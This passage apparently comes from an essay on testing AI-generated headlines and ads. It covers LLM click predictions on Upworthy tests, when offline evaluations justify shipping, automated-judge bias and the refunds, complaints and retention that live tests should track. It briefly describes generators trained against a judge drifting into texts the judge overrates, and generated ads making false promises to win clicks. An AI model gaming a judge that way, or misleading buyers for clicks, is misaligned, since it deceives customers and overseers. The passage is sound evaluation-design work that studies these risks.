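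Persson and colleagues tried this on 417 Upworthy tests in which one headline was a question and the other wasn't. Questions lowered the actual CTR by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini's predictions, averaged over ten attempts per headline, showed only 39% of that effect. Linear calibration raised this to 48%, and two more flexible methods raised it to 62% and 68%. They describe the flexible methods as closing the gap only in the sense that the remaining difference could be due to chance.

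They also warn that success on past changes doesn't guarantee success on a new kind of change. They recommend running a small human pilot, and making it larger when the text is unusual or a wrong decision would have serious consequences. Long-term results are harder to predict because simulated clicks have to predict real clicks, and real clicks have to predict whether people stay.

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, asks whether gains in an offline score have predicted live gains for similar changes in the past. If so, a company can launch changes with a large enough predicted gain, drop those with a large enough predicted loss, and test the rest live. In an invented example where offline gains explain 60% of the variation in true live gains and the company accepts a 10% risk of error, it would launch 14% of changes, drop 6%, and test the other 80% live.

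An automated judge can bias the calculation if its error rates differ between old and new texts. In the same example, if the judge misses three percentage points more of the new system's good answers than of the old system's, a true improvement of 2.0 points appears as a loss of 0.25. Adding test questions makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Training a generator against a judge is likely to create the opposite bias, where the judge overrates the new texts. Past launches are then a poor guide, unless their generators were also trained against that judge.

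Schultzberg also tested the rule on 183 pairs of Upworthy headlines. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. Differences in this score explained only about 2% of the variation in click gains, and the rule sent every change to a live test. The score measured clarity, so other offline scores might still predict clicks. But the result suggests that rewarding a generator for clicks would do little to make its headlines clearer.

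A rule that lets a company launch some changes without a live test creates another feedback loop, because the company stops measuring those changes. Schultzberg proved that the data from the remaining tests can look the same whether none or all of the untested launches are harmful. The remedy is to live-test a random sample of those changes anyway. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) adds that offline and live rankings can disagree if people change their behaviour in response to the new model. For example, readers might learn to ignore promises of free delivery.

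### What a live test should measure

Because false promises can attract clicks from real users, a live test needs to measure refunds, complaints, retention and the accuracy of the ads as well as clicks. The published results for Alibaba's titles cover only clicks and revenue, although a shopping platform is well placed to count refunds too.

Refunds can give an early warning. In the example where half of the misled buyers return their shoes, compared with one in ten of the others, about 25 purchases from each ad are enough to detect the difference. That takes roughly 25,000 impressions per ad, far fewer than the 575,000 needed to show that the false ad leads to fewer kept purchases. Detecting a smaller rise in the refund rate, from 10% to 12%, takes about 3,800 purchases per ad, or nearly four million impressions. Refunds also have to be counted until the return period ends.

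Complaints are rarer still, but they can reveal what went wrong if the platform has stored the exact text that each customer saw.

To measure retention, the platform must keep each person in the same group for months. If it chooses a new text for every impression, most people see both generated and human-written ads, and nobody can tell which kind made them stay or leave. A small group that continues to see only human-written ads would allow a longer comparison.

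Reviewers should check accuracy directly, because some buyers never notice that an ad misled them. They should compare a random sample of the ads people saw with the ads' landing pages, without knowing the predicted scores. If the generator adapts its text to each reader, they should sample the ads shown to each kind of reader separately, since an overall average can hide a problem that affects only 2% of readers.

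The company should set its limits for refunds and false claims before the test, and launch the new ads only if the results rule out anything above those limits. Finding no significant increase isn't enough, because the test may be too small to detect one. The shoe shop could detect the false ad's higher click rate after 3,800 impressions of each text, but by then each would have brought in only about four to six purchases, too few for a useful estimate of the refund rate.
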